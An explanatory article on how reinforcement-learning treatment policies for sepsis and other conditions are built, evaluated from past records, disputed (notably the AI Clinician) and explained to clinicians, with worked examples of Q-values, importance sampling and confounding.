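# Explaining AI Treatment Recommendations to Clinicians: Interpretable and Hierarchical Policies in Medicine

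## How does a computer learn a treatment policy?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. Much of this software makes predictions, such as the probability that a patient will die in hospital, using data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A smaller group of systems recommends treatment. They recommend a drug and dose for the next few hours, then make a new recommendation based on how the patient has changed. These recommendations come from a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each state a patient can be in. Researchers usually derive such policies from old hospital records using reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and they have often studied sepsis treatment in intensive care.

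The resulting policies are hard to inspect. A doctor may see only two numbers, one for fluid and one for a drug that raises blood pressure, and has to decide whether to act on them. The content of a useful explanation depends on how the computer arrived at those numbers.

### From prediction to policy

Knowing that a patient may die is not enough to decide what dose to give now. A high risk of death gives a doctor reason to worry, but the doctor still needs to know whether another litre of fluid would lower or raise that risk.

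A computer also learns a treatment policy differently from a predictive model. Researchers build a predictive model by supervised learning, which means they fit it to past cases that each come with the right answer (died, survived). Treatment records don't include a right answer, because they show what the doctors gave and what happened to the patient, but not what would have happened at another dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) point out that the few studies of AI explanations with clinical experts have tended to deal with diagnosis, which has a gold standard for scoring answers, unlike dosing in sepsis.

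Doctors also make treatment decisions in sequence, and a dose given at noon affects the patient's condition at four o'clock. Medical researchers call a policy for such decisions a dynamic treatment regime, defined as "a sequence of decision rules, one per stage of intervention". *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work. It reviews 46 clinical studies of reinforcement learning, most of them in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, where doctors repeatedly adjust treatment as the patient responds.

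### States, actions, rewards

Reinforcement learning describes such a problem using states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The state is the patient's recorded condition at one time, the action is the treatment chosen then, and the reward is a number that scores what followed. Transition probabilities give how likely a patient in one state, on a given treatment, is to be in each possible state at the next step. A policy, usually written π, maps every state to an action.

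Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. This is a strong assumption for patients. A patient whose blood pressure has just dropped to a certain level and one whose blood pressure has just climbed back to it count as the same, unless the state also records the trend.

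The computer looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, for which Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $N$ is the length of the sequence. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the courses the illness might take, weighted by their probability.

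The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, measures how good a single decision is. It is the total reward expected from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ now and following the policy from then on. Once the computer has the Q-values of the best policy, it only has to pick the treatment with the largest Q-value in each state.

A program can learn Q-values for a board game by trial and error, losing thousands of games along the way, but experimenting on patients like that is unacceptable. Offline RL therefore learns only from past records. These records reflect the behaviour policy, which is the pattern of treatment that clinicians actually followed, and the computer has to use them to work out how a different policy would have fared. It can learn very little about treatments that clinicians hardly ever gave.

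### A two-step example

Gross includes a toy model of sepsis that is small enough to solve by hand. A patient starts in a state where the doctor can give treatment A or B. After A, the patient survives with probability 0.3 and moves to a second state, still ill, with probability 0.7. After B, the patient moves to the second state with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.6. The second state offers one treatment, after which the patient survives with probability 0.8. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 1, so the expected reward is the probability of survival.

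The calculation runs backwards. The second state is worth 0.8, and the Q-values at the start follow from that:

- $Q(\text{start}, A) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$
- $Q(\text{start}, B) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.32$

So the best policy gives A. But 0.56 of A's 0.86 comes from patients who are still ill after the first step and recover at the second. If the hospital had only a poorer treatment for the second state, with survival of 0.5, A's value would fall to 0.65, even though A itself was unchanged. A's value also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the later recoveries count half as much, and A's value drops from 0.86 to 0.58. Few patients would agree that surviving a step later is worth half as much, which is a good reason to keep $\gamma$ close to 1 in medicine.

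The toy model's probabilities are given, but in a hospital the computer has to estimate them. The simplest way is to count. If 100 past patients in the starting state received A and 70 of them moved to the second state, the estimate is 0.7. If only three patients ever received B, the estimate for B is nearly useless, but the computer still uses it to calculate a Q-value that looks as exact as any other.

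### Sepsis and the dispute over dosing

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. The GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators (2025), in *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021. Those deaths were almost a third of all deaths worldwide that year, when COVID-19 pushed the number up.

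Doctors treat the infection with antimicrobial drugs. The patient's blood pressure may also fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood, a condition called septic shock. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, which narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and a vasopressor can cut the blood supply to the tissues it is meant to protect. Many patients in shock get both treatments, but doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and how soon to start the vasopressor.

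Guidelines leave much of this open. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), a 69-member panel suggests giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient, but rates the certainty of the evidence for this as low. It rates the certainty as very low for the usual order of fluid first, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. For patients whose organs are still short of blood after the first 30 ml per kilogram, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital.

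Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested this question in the ARISE FLUIDS trial. They randomly assigned 1,000 patients with early septic shock, at 51 sites in three countries, to either little fluid and immediate vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first 24 hours. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group.

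This result has two possible explanations. The choice may matter little for most patients, within the range that the trial compared. Or perhaps some patients do better with fluid and others with vasopressors, and these differences cancel out in the average. Developers of treatment policies work on the assumption that the second explanation is right, and hope to learn from thousands of records which patient needs what, and when.

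### Building the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt, a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care. It was built much as described above, and every step involved a choice that a clinician might want to know about.

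The records came from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of intensive-care stays in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The team took 17,083 admissions with sepsis and extracted 48 variables for each, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and treatments received. They divided up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis into 4-hour blocks, averaging measurements such as heart rate within each block and summing others such as urine output.

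To define the states, the researchers used an algorithm to group blocks with similar values into 750 clusters. More clusters would have described patients more finely but left too few records in each. Nagendran and colleagues explain that a new patient is assigned to the cluster whose average values are closest to the patient's own. The policy then bases its recommendation only on that cluster. Two further states, death and discharge, end the sequence.

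The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For both, the lowest level meant none, and the other four split the doses clinicians had given into quarters. The top fluid level covered everything above 530 ml in four hours, so 600 ml and two litres counted as the same fluid level.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting, and excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration, in which the computer starts from a random policy, calculates its value in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

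They built 500 such models from different samples of the data, using 80% for learning and 20% for choosing among the results. They then tested the chosen policy on a second database of 79,073 admissions, where mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched the recommendations. Critics soon disputed this finding. Wighton's announcement for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, quoted one of the study's senior authors as saying that the system had learnt from 100,000 patients, but that number includes the test data, and the policy was learnt from 13,666 admissions.

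On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the later ARISE FLUIDS trial, a general shift toward less fluid and more vasopressor showed no gain in days alive and out of hospital, though the AI Clinician's developers had always argued for fitting the dose to each patient.

A few months after the original paper, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended several of their choices in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They did not reward the computer for restoring blood pressure, which doctors watch from hour to hour, because trials had shown that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still worsen long-term survival. Experienced clinicians also warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". Theиr policy was restricted to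 treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

They conceded that the 4-hour block was quite coarse and a compromise with the available data. Peake and colleagues report that in the ARISE FLUIDS trial, the median time to starting vasopressors was 0.4 hours in one group and 1.4 hours in the other. This one-hour difference fits inside a single block, so the AI Clinician could not have represented it.

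Komorowski and colleagues also insisted that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Others have since used the method, sometimes for narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a single decision, when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They used four datasets covering 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, learning the rule from some of the data and testing it on the rest.

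### What there is to explain

The main question about a prediction is which facts about the patient raised or lowered the probability. A list that scores each input partly answers this question, but it leaves out most of what a doctor would ask about a recommended dose.

In the toy model, the reason for giving A is a comparison of 0.86 with 0.32, which a ranking of the patient's measurements would not show. When Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors explanations of the AI Clinician's advice, they listed the five measurements closest to the average of the patient's cluster. This list explains why the software put the patient in that cluster, but not why it then recommended one dose over another.

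A recommendation also depends on what happens after the first step. A's value of 0.86 is correct only if most patients are still ill after that step and then get the treatment that saves 80% of them. A doctor who knows that the second treatment is unavailable tonight, or unsuitable for this patient, has good reason to distrust this value, but only if someone has told the doctor about the assumption.

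The reward can also lead a computer to choose a different dose than a doctor would, even when both use the same probabilities. The AI Clinician's reward is +100 for survival, so a patient who walks home scores the same as one who leaves hospital on permanent dialysis. Frommeyer and colleagues list tolerability, cost and quality of life among the things a treatment plan has to take into account besides survival, but a policy accounts only for what its developers put into the reward.

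A policy can also score well for reasons that would alarm a clinician, and its survival rate won't reveal them. Gross trained a policy on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers had built from the same Boston records. It saved 87.5% of simulated patients, the highest rate possible in that simulation, where the worst possible policy saves 63.3%. But in 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced its choice was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose, largely regardless of how well the patient's organs were working.

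Researchers have tried three main ways to make policies understandable. A hierarchical policy splits the decision into levels, with an upper level choosing the kind of treatment and lower levels settling the details. An interpretable policy, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to read in full and apply by hand. Post hoc explanation leaves the opaque policy unchanged and uses a separate method after training to explain its recommendations.

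## Why is a good score on past records not enough to trust a policy?

A bad policy can have a clear explanation, so a doctor who understands why the software recommends a dose still needs to know whether patients do better when doctors follow its recommendations. Researchers would test a new drug in a trial, but developers of treatment policies usually use existing hospital records to estimate how patients would have fared if their doctors had followed the policy. This is called off-policy evaluation because the records come from how doctors actually treated patients, known as the behaviour policy, rather than from the new policy.

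### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

One common method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors make two decisions for each patient, choosing treatment A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a new policy always chooses B. The patients who got B both times show how the new policy would have worked out. They are rarer in the records than they would be under the new policy, so the method gives each one extra weight.

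Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of patient $n$ as

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got at step $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would choose it. A patient who got B twice has a weight of (1/0.2) × (1/0.2) = 25. A patient who got A even once has a weight of 0, because the new policy never chooses A.

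The policy's score is the average of weight times reward, $R_n$, over all $N$ patients. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_n R_n \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Among 100 patients, with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, an average of four will have had B twice. If three of those four survived, both formulas give 0.75. But if by chance six patients had B twice and five survived, the basic formula gives 125/100, an impossible survival rate of 125%. The weighted formula gives 125/150, or 0.83. It always stays within the range of the real outcomes, but it has a bias that shrinks only as the number of patients grows. One more death among those six patients would lower the weighted score from 0.83 to 0.67, whatever happened to the other 94.

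The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. If the computer puts the chance of B at 10% when it is really 20%, the weight of a patient who got B twice rises from 25 to 100. The method also assumes that the new policy chooses only treatments that doctors have given in that state, because the records contain no data for scoring any others. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) makes this assumption explicit.

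In practice the weights differ from patient to patient, and a few large ones can swamp the rest. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, which *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) defines in a form equivalent to

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Six patients who each have a weight of 25 count as six patients. If ten patients each have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 100, the eleven count as about 1.2 patients, because nearly the whole score depends on one person.

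### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Sepsis patients go through many more than two decisions. In the records that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay was 13 four-hour blocks. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with a policy at each block, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for all 13. If the policy recommends a single treatment in each state, every patient whose treatment differed from it at any point gets a weight of zero.

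Gottesman and colleagues measured this problem on a policy built much like the AI Clinician, from the same Boston database. Their paper came out some months before the AI Clinician's, and three of the AI Clinician's developers were among its authors. The test data held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had any weight. These 25 were also unusual, with an average stay of 3.7 blocks. Even for a policy that always picked the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

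The unweighted scores were many orders of magnitude beyond the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted scores were believable but too spread out to rank the policies with any confidence. By one weighted method, the best policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors. The only patients who had any weight in that policy's score were those whose doctors had given neither, and such patients are usually not very ill.

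Developers can avoid importance sampling by calculating a policy's value from the estimated transition probabilities. This gave steadier scores, but the scores averaged about 70, even though a policy that saved every patient should have scored only about 50 after discounting.

Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise developers to stay close to what doctors already do. This limits how much a policy can change care, as Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics make patients pass excess fluid, and the policy decides each day whether to give one. In 36 of its 60 states, the choice seemed to make little difference, so the policy leaves it to the doctor. In 22 it recommends what most doctors did, and in only two does it go against the majority. The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805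 hospital stays. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval that just includes no change. When the team removed the rule that left some decisions to the doctor, no version of the policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, which illustrates how hard it is to get a trustworthy score from past records for a policy that departs far from practice.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

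Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the best-known criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They began with a graph in the original paper that compared policies across its 500 models. In most of those models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Jeter and colleagues thought this result was absurd and suspected that the scoring method was at fault.

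They then rebuilt the system on 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, using one-hour blocks. The rebuilt policy's score corresponded to a mortality of about 30%, against 40% for the doctors. But one patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch, and the policy recommended no treatment during that time.

Jeter and colleagues blamed the scoring method, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors departed from the policy. If a policy recommends no treatment for the sickest patients but their doctors treat them, any deaths among those patients lower the doctors' score and barely affect the policy's. They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can crash, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one block, so the record shows a vasopressor alongside normal average blood pressure.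 A computer could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them, and little would correct the mistake because the computer gets no reward for restoring blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later. They agreed that the no-drug policy had scored well only because the method kept the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician had benefited in the same way. A policy shaped by that bias would mostly recommend no drugs, they argued, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They dismissed the untreated patient as a single cherry-picked case from a different model. The real doctors had also tolerated that patient's low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. To check their own model, they simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of the simulated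 patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones.

The reply is convincing about the rebuilt system, which differed too much from the original to prove anything against it, but weaker on the scoring. The AI Clinician learned its doses from the transition probabilities, and importance sampling was used afterwards to score the policy. A bias in the scoring could therefore have inflated the score without pushing the policy towards giving no drugs. The simulation doesn't settle the matter either, because it tests the model on treatments doctors usually chose, while the claim that the policy does better than doctors depends on treatments they didn't choose.

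Komorowski and colleagues also pointed to the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. On a graph, mortality forms a U, rising as the dose moves above or below the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues drew this graph for their own policy, for one that picked doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

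Mortality rises along the no-treatment curve because the distance from a recommended dose of zero is the dose given, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. The other policies produce similar curves because most of the doses they can recommend are small compared with the largest doses that doctors give. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that their graph averages each patient's dose differences over the whole stay, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed the recommendations.

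Jeter and colleagues also noticed that the curves differed between the two databases. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who got 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, but in the second, much larger database it didn't change. Komorowski and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the small Boston test set and to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does any harm. If they are right, the larger database gives little reason to prefer the recommended amount of fluid to a smaller one.

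### What the doctor saw and the records left out

More patients would solve the problem of small effective samples, but not confounding. A confounder is anything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and in intensive care the main one is severity. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. The computer can compare similarly sick patients if the state records severity well, but not if the doctor acted on something missing from the records.

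Imagine 200 patients in the same recorded state, half of whom look worse at the bedside. Of those who look worse, 50% die without a drug and 40% die with it. Of the others, 10% die without it and 5% die with it, so the drug lowers mortality in both groups. Doctors give it to 80 of the 100 patients who look worse and to 20 of the other 100. Among the 100 treated patients, 32 + 1 = 33 die. Among the 100 untreated patients, 10 + 8 = 18 die. An algorithm given only the recorded state will estimate that the drug nearly doubles mortality, and records of 200,000 such patients would give the same estimate. Importance sampling doesn't help, because its weights can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

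Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of minimal treatment to learn from, the algorithm rated it above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

Limiting the actions a policy can choose can also make its recommendations misleading. When the team let a policy control only intubation, the policy recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to provide more care. The excess disappeared once the policy could also use fluids and vasopressors.

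Even information in the records can get lost when developers compress it into states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when the process used 200 clusters. Two hospitals could use the same method on the same data and get different advice for most patients.

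### When the reward measures how ill the patient was

Severity can also distort a score through the reward, even when the records include it. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, investigated this in a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covered the 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. Its reward was based mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

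The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, far too small for importance sampling, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation. This method learns new Q-values for a finished policy to estimate how patients would do under it. It uses data from all the patients, but the estimate is only as accurate as the Q-values. Estimating the gain directly from the Q-values that the policy had learned in training gave figures 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation.

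Rhee compared five families of algorithm under a common reward, and none showed a clear gain over the doctors. Rhee also designed 14 rewards and tested the most important ones on a single algorithm. Some used the raw outcome. Others used only the difference between each patient's actual disability and what Rhee had predicted from facts known before treatment.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
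|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| The same, with the penalty also adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

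In a fair comparison, subtracting the prediction should not change the gap between the two policies' scores. The prediction depends only on facts from before treatment, and both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting it changes both scores by the same amount. If the gap shrinks, the evaluation must have been counting some of the patients' original severity as an effect of treatment.

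The three-month figures do not test this alone, because the adjusted rewards also left out a separate penalty for death and a small bonus for a good recovery. The whole gain disappeared in the one-year comparison, which is a cleaner test. The adjustment may also hide up to 27% of the real benefit, by Rhee's estimate, but adding that back still leaves a very small gain. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units, so even the +0.0101 gain was only about 6% of a point.

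The usual check for confounding, the E-value, would have missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result, but the distortion here came from a recorded factor, through the reward. By Rhee's calculation, which is not the standard one, the +0.0101 gain had an E-value of 18.37, which would seem very reassuring.

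Rhee leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning can improve stroke care. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to gain, and 98.3% of the patient features barely changed between the policy's two decisions, so there was hardly a sequence to learn from. Rhee proposes a checklist for future studies that includes a minimum effective sample size of 10%, an adjusted reward, and confirmation by a method outside reinforcement learning. The checklist is based on experience with one registry, and nobody has yet validated it on others.

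### Vasopressin for 87% of patients

The OVISS study of vasopressin, by Kalimouttou and colleagues, is more careful than most. Its policy recommends every hour whether to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The team trained the policy on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on data from 628 other patients at the same hospitals and 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere.

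Doctors in the outside hospitals gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. The rule would have given it to 87%. It would have started the drug a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule scored 31 reward points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The interval for the held-out California patients alone was −48 to 129.

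Because the rule differs so much from practice, few records match it closely. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin from their doctors and would also have received it under the rule, only 338 (14%) would have started it in the same hour. Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore also compared patients hour by hour according to whether their treatment agreed with the rule, adjusting for recorded differences between them. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) and of needing kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but not of needing a ventilator (1.00). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own practice.

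The team then looked for confounding in several ways:

- They calculated an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the result if it was linked to both following the rule and dying by a factor of about one and a half, which is not a great deal.
- They added information about the hospital and intensive-care unit in the largest dataset. The odds ratio there was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, so it no longer excluded the possibility of no effect.
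- They tested an outcome that the rule should not affect, namely whether deaths fell in odd or even hours, and found no association (1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44).
- They tested a made-up rule of starting vasopressin two hours after onset for everyone, and found no association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

The made-up rule is a useful test because it suggests that the method does not favour just any rule for early vasopressin. The test using odd and even hours is less informative. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours, so this test would not detect hidden differences in severity.

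Attentive care may be a bigger concern here than hidden severity. Doctors tend to add vasopressin for patients who look worse, which should make early use look harmful, but the study found the opposite. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that a team that starts vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely, and that this attention could be what saves lives.

The results also depend a good deal on the points chosen for the reward, a choice The Bottom Line considers arbitrary. Its *OVISS*, a clinicians' review of the study, lists the reward's parts: minus 20 points for death, plus 1 for each hour survived, plus 3 for improving organ function, and plus 1 each for better lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. Counting only the points for death and survival, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When Kalimouttou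 and colleagues gave the parts equal weights, the results were no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour blocks, and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

The reviewer also objects that the algorithm could, without penalty, choose treatments that doctors had never given to patients in the same state, and that the policy had no data on heart scans or how quickly colour returned to a pressed fingertip. The reviewer still wants such a system tried in practice, with a human checking its decisions. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality, but they did not tailor the start time to each patient, so they don't show whether better timing would help.

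### From records to patients

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy on six rungs. Developers first have to show that the states, actions and reward make clinical sense (formulation), that the records can support a comparison with current practice (identification), that the policy scores better in that comparison (estimation), and that the score holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions (stress testing). They then have to test the policy in real care (prospective evaluation) and monitor it after it is introduced (lifecycle evidence).

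The AI Clinician's published results reach the estimation stage, but the earlier stages are in dispute. OVISS also went through stress tests, with mixed results. The stroke policy's estimated performance looked good until Rhee stress-tested its reward. Zhao finds few prospective evaluations across the field and thinks studies should report sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and have not yet found the best treatment.

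The AI Clinician's developers planned tests in hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes an initial study in which the software would run on patient data in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15. The team showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors to check whether the advice was safe. A study this small can reveal dangerous recommendations and software faults, but it can't show an effect on survival.

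ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the follow-up, which would use the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. It was meant to test whether the software could run in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned completion date of June 2023, a status of "unknown" and no update since February 2023. The team does not appear to have published results from either study.

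A randomised trial of vasopressin timing is under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock (CASPER-Pilot)* describes a plan to enrol 300 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. An alert prompts doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms per minute in one group, and between 20 and 35 in the other. For an 80 kg patient, the median doses in OVISS are about 16 micrograms per minute under the rule and 30 in practice, so the two groups roughly reproduce that contrast. But the trial will not test the OVISS rule itself, because the alert depends on the norepinephrine dose alone. The trial mainly aims to find out whether alerts can get the two groups to start vasopressin at different doses, and with 300 patients it could detect only a very large difference in mortality.

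Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on people in other areas of medicine. Zhao cites work by Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas (2014) on automatic control of the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a decision support system for people with diabetes on daily injections, for which Jafar, Pasqua and colleagues (2024) reported both simulated and clinical results. According to Zhao, studies of health apps use randomisation more often, though many measure a short-term change in behaviour rather than lasting health. Success in these areas would not show that a sepsis policy works, because the records, the patients and the consequences of a wrong dose are different.

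A bedside trial also tests how doctors respond to the software's recommendations, which past records cannot show. Doctors will accept some recommendations, change or delay others and ignore the rest, so patients receive the combined policy of doctor and software, which may do better or worse than the software's policy alone. Once a hospital adopts the software, it also influences the treatments in new records, so developers who later learn from those records will partly be learning from their own earlier policy.

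### Which faults can a reader of the policy find?

Gottesman and colleagues recommend showing policies to expert clinicians because scores on past records are so unreliable. A doctor who could read the AI Clinician's full rule would notice if it withheld treatment from the sickest patients or gave vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. A list of inputs would show that a policy doesn't use heart scans, and a list of rewards would show that 24 hours and a discharge can score the same as 44 hours and a death. An account of which inputs matter most could show that a policy mainly continues the last dose, as Gross's simulated policy seemed to do.

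Confounding is much harder to spot, because an explanation drawn from the policy can't reveal what the records left out. The OVISS rule is to start vasopressin earlier and in more patients. Any intensive-care doctor can understand that, and Kalimouttou and colleagues offer several biological reasons why it might work. But the rule and the reasons would be the same even if attentive care produced the whole benefit. In the stroke study, the problem was in how the evaluation credited outcomes to treatments, and a doctor could have found every recommended drug sensible without suspecting it.

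A policy also doesn't show how many patients are behind a recommendation, although developers could easily display the number. In nearly a third of its states, the AI Clinician recommends a rarely tried treatment. On a screen that shows only the dose, these recommendations look the same as the others.

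## Who answers for the decision, and what must be explained by law?

Suppose a doctor gives a dose that the AI Clinician recommends but that doctors in the old records rarely gave, and the patient dies. The doctor made the final decision, but the dose came from a policy whose developers never saw the patient. Whether it is fair to blame the doctor depends partly on what the doctor could have found out about the recommendation, a subject that law in the United States and Europe now also covers.

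### Control and understanding

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) uses the AI Clinician as its example of this problem, and discusses moral accountability rather than legal liability. Many philosophers, following an idea that goes back to Aristotle, hold a person responsible for an action only if they had control over it (the control condition) and understood it and its likely consequences well enough (the epistemic condition). Recklessness and negligence are no excuse. A doctor who injects the wrong drug is excused if the manufacturer mislabelled the vial, but not if the label was correct and the doctor didn't read it.

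A doctor using the AI Clinician can always refuse its advice, and so meets both conditions for the final choice. But by then the software has already interpreted the patient's data, a step the doctor can neither control nor understand. Habli and colleagues describe three ways the software could go wrong. Electronic records don't capture the fluid patients lose through their skin and breath, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. It might also treat a bizarre blood result as accurate when a doctor would dismiss it as a sampling error. And because the policy uses only the patient's present state, it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that clinicians would normally avoid.

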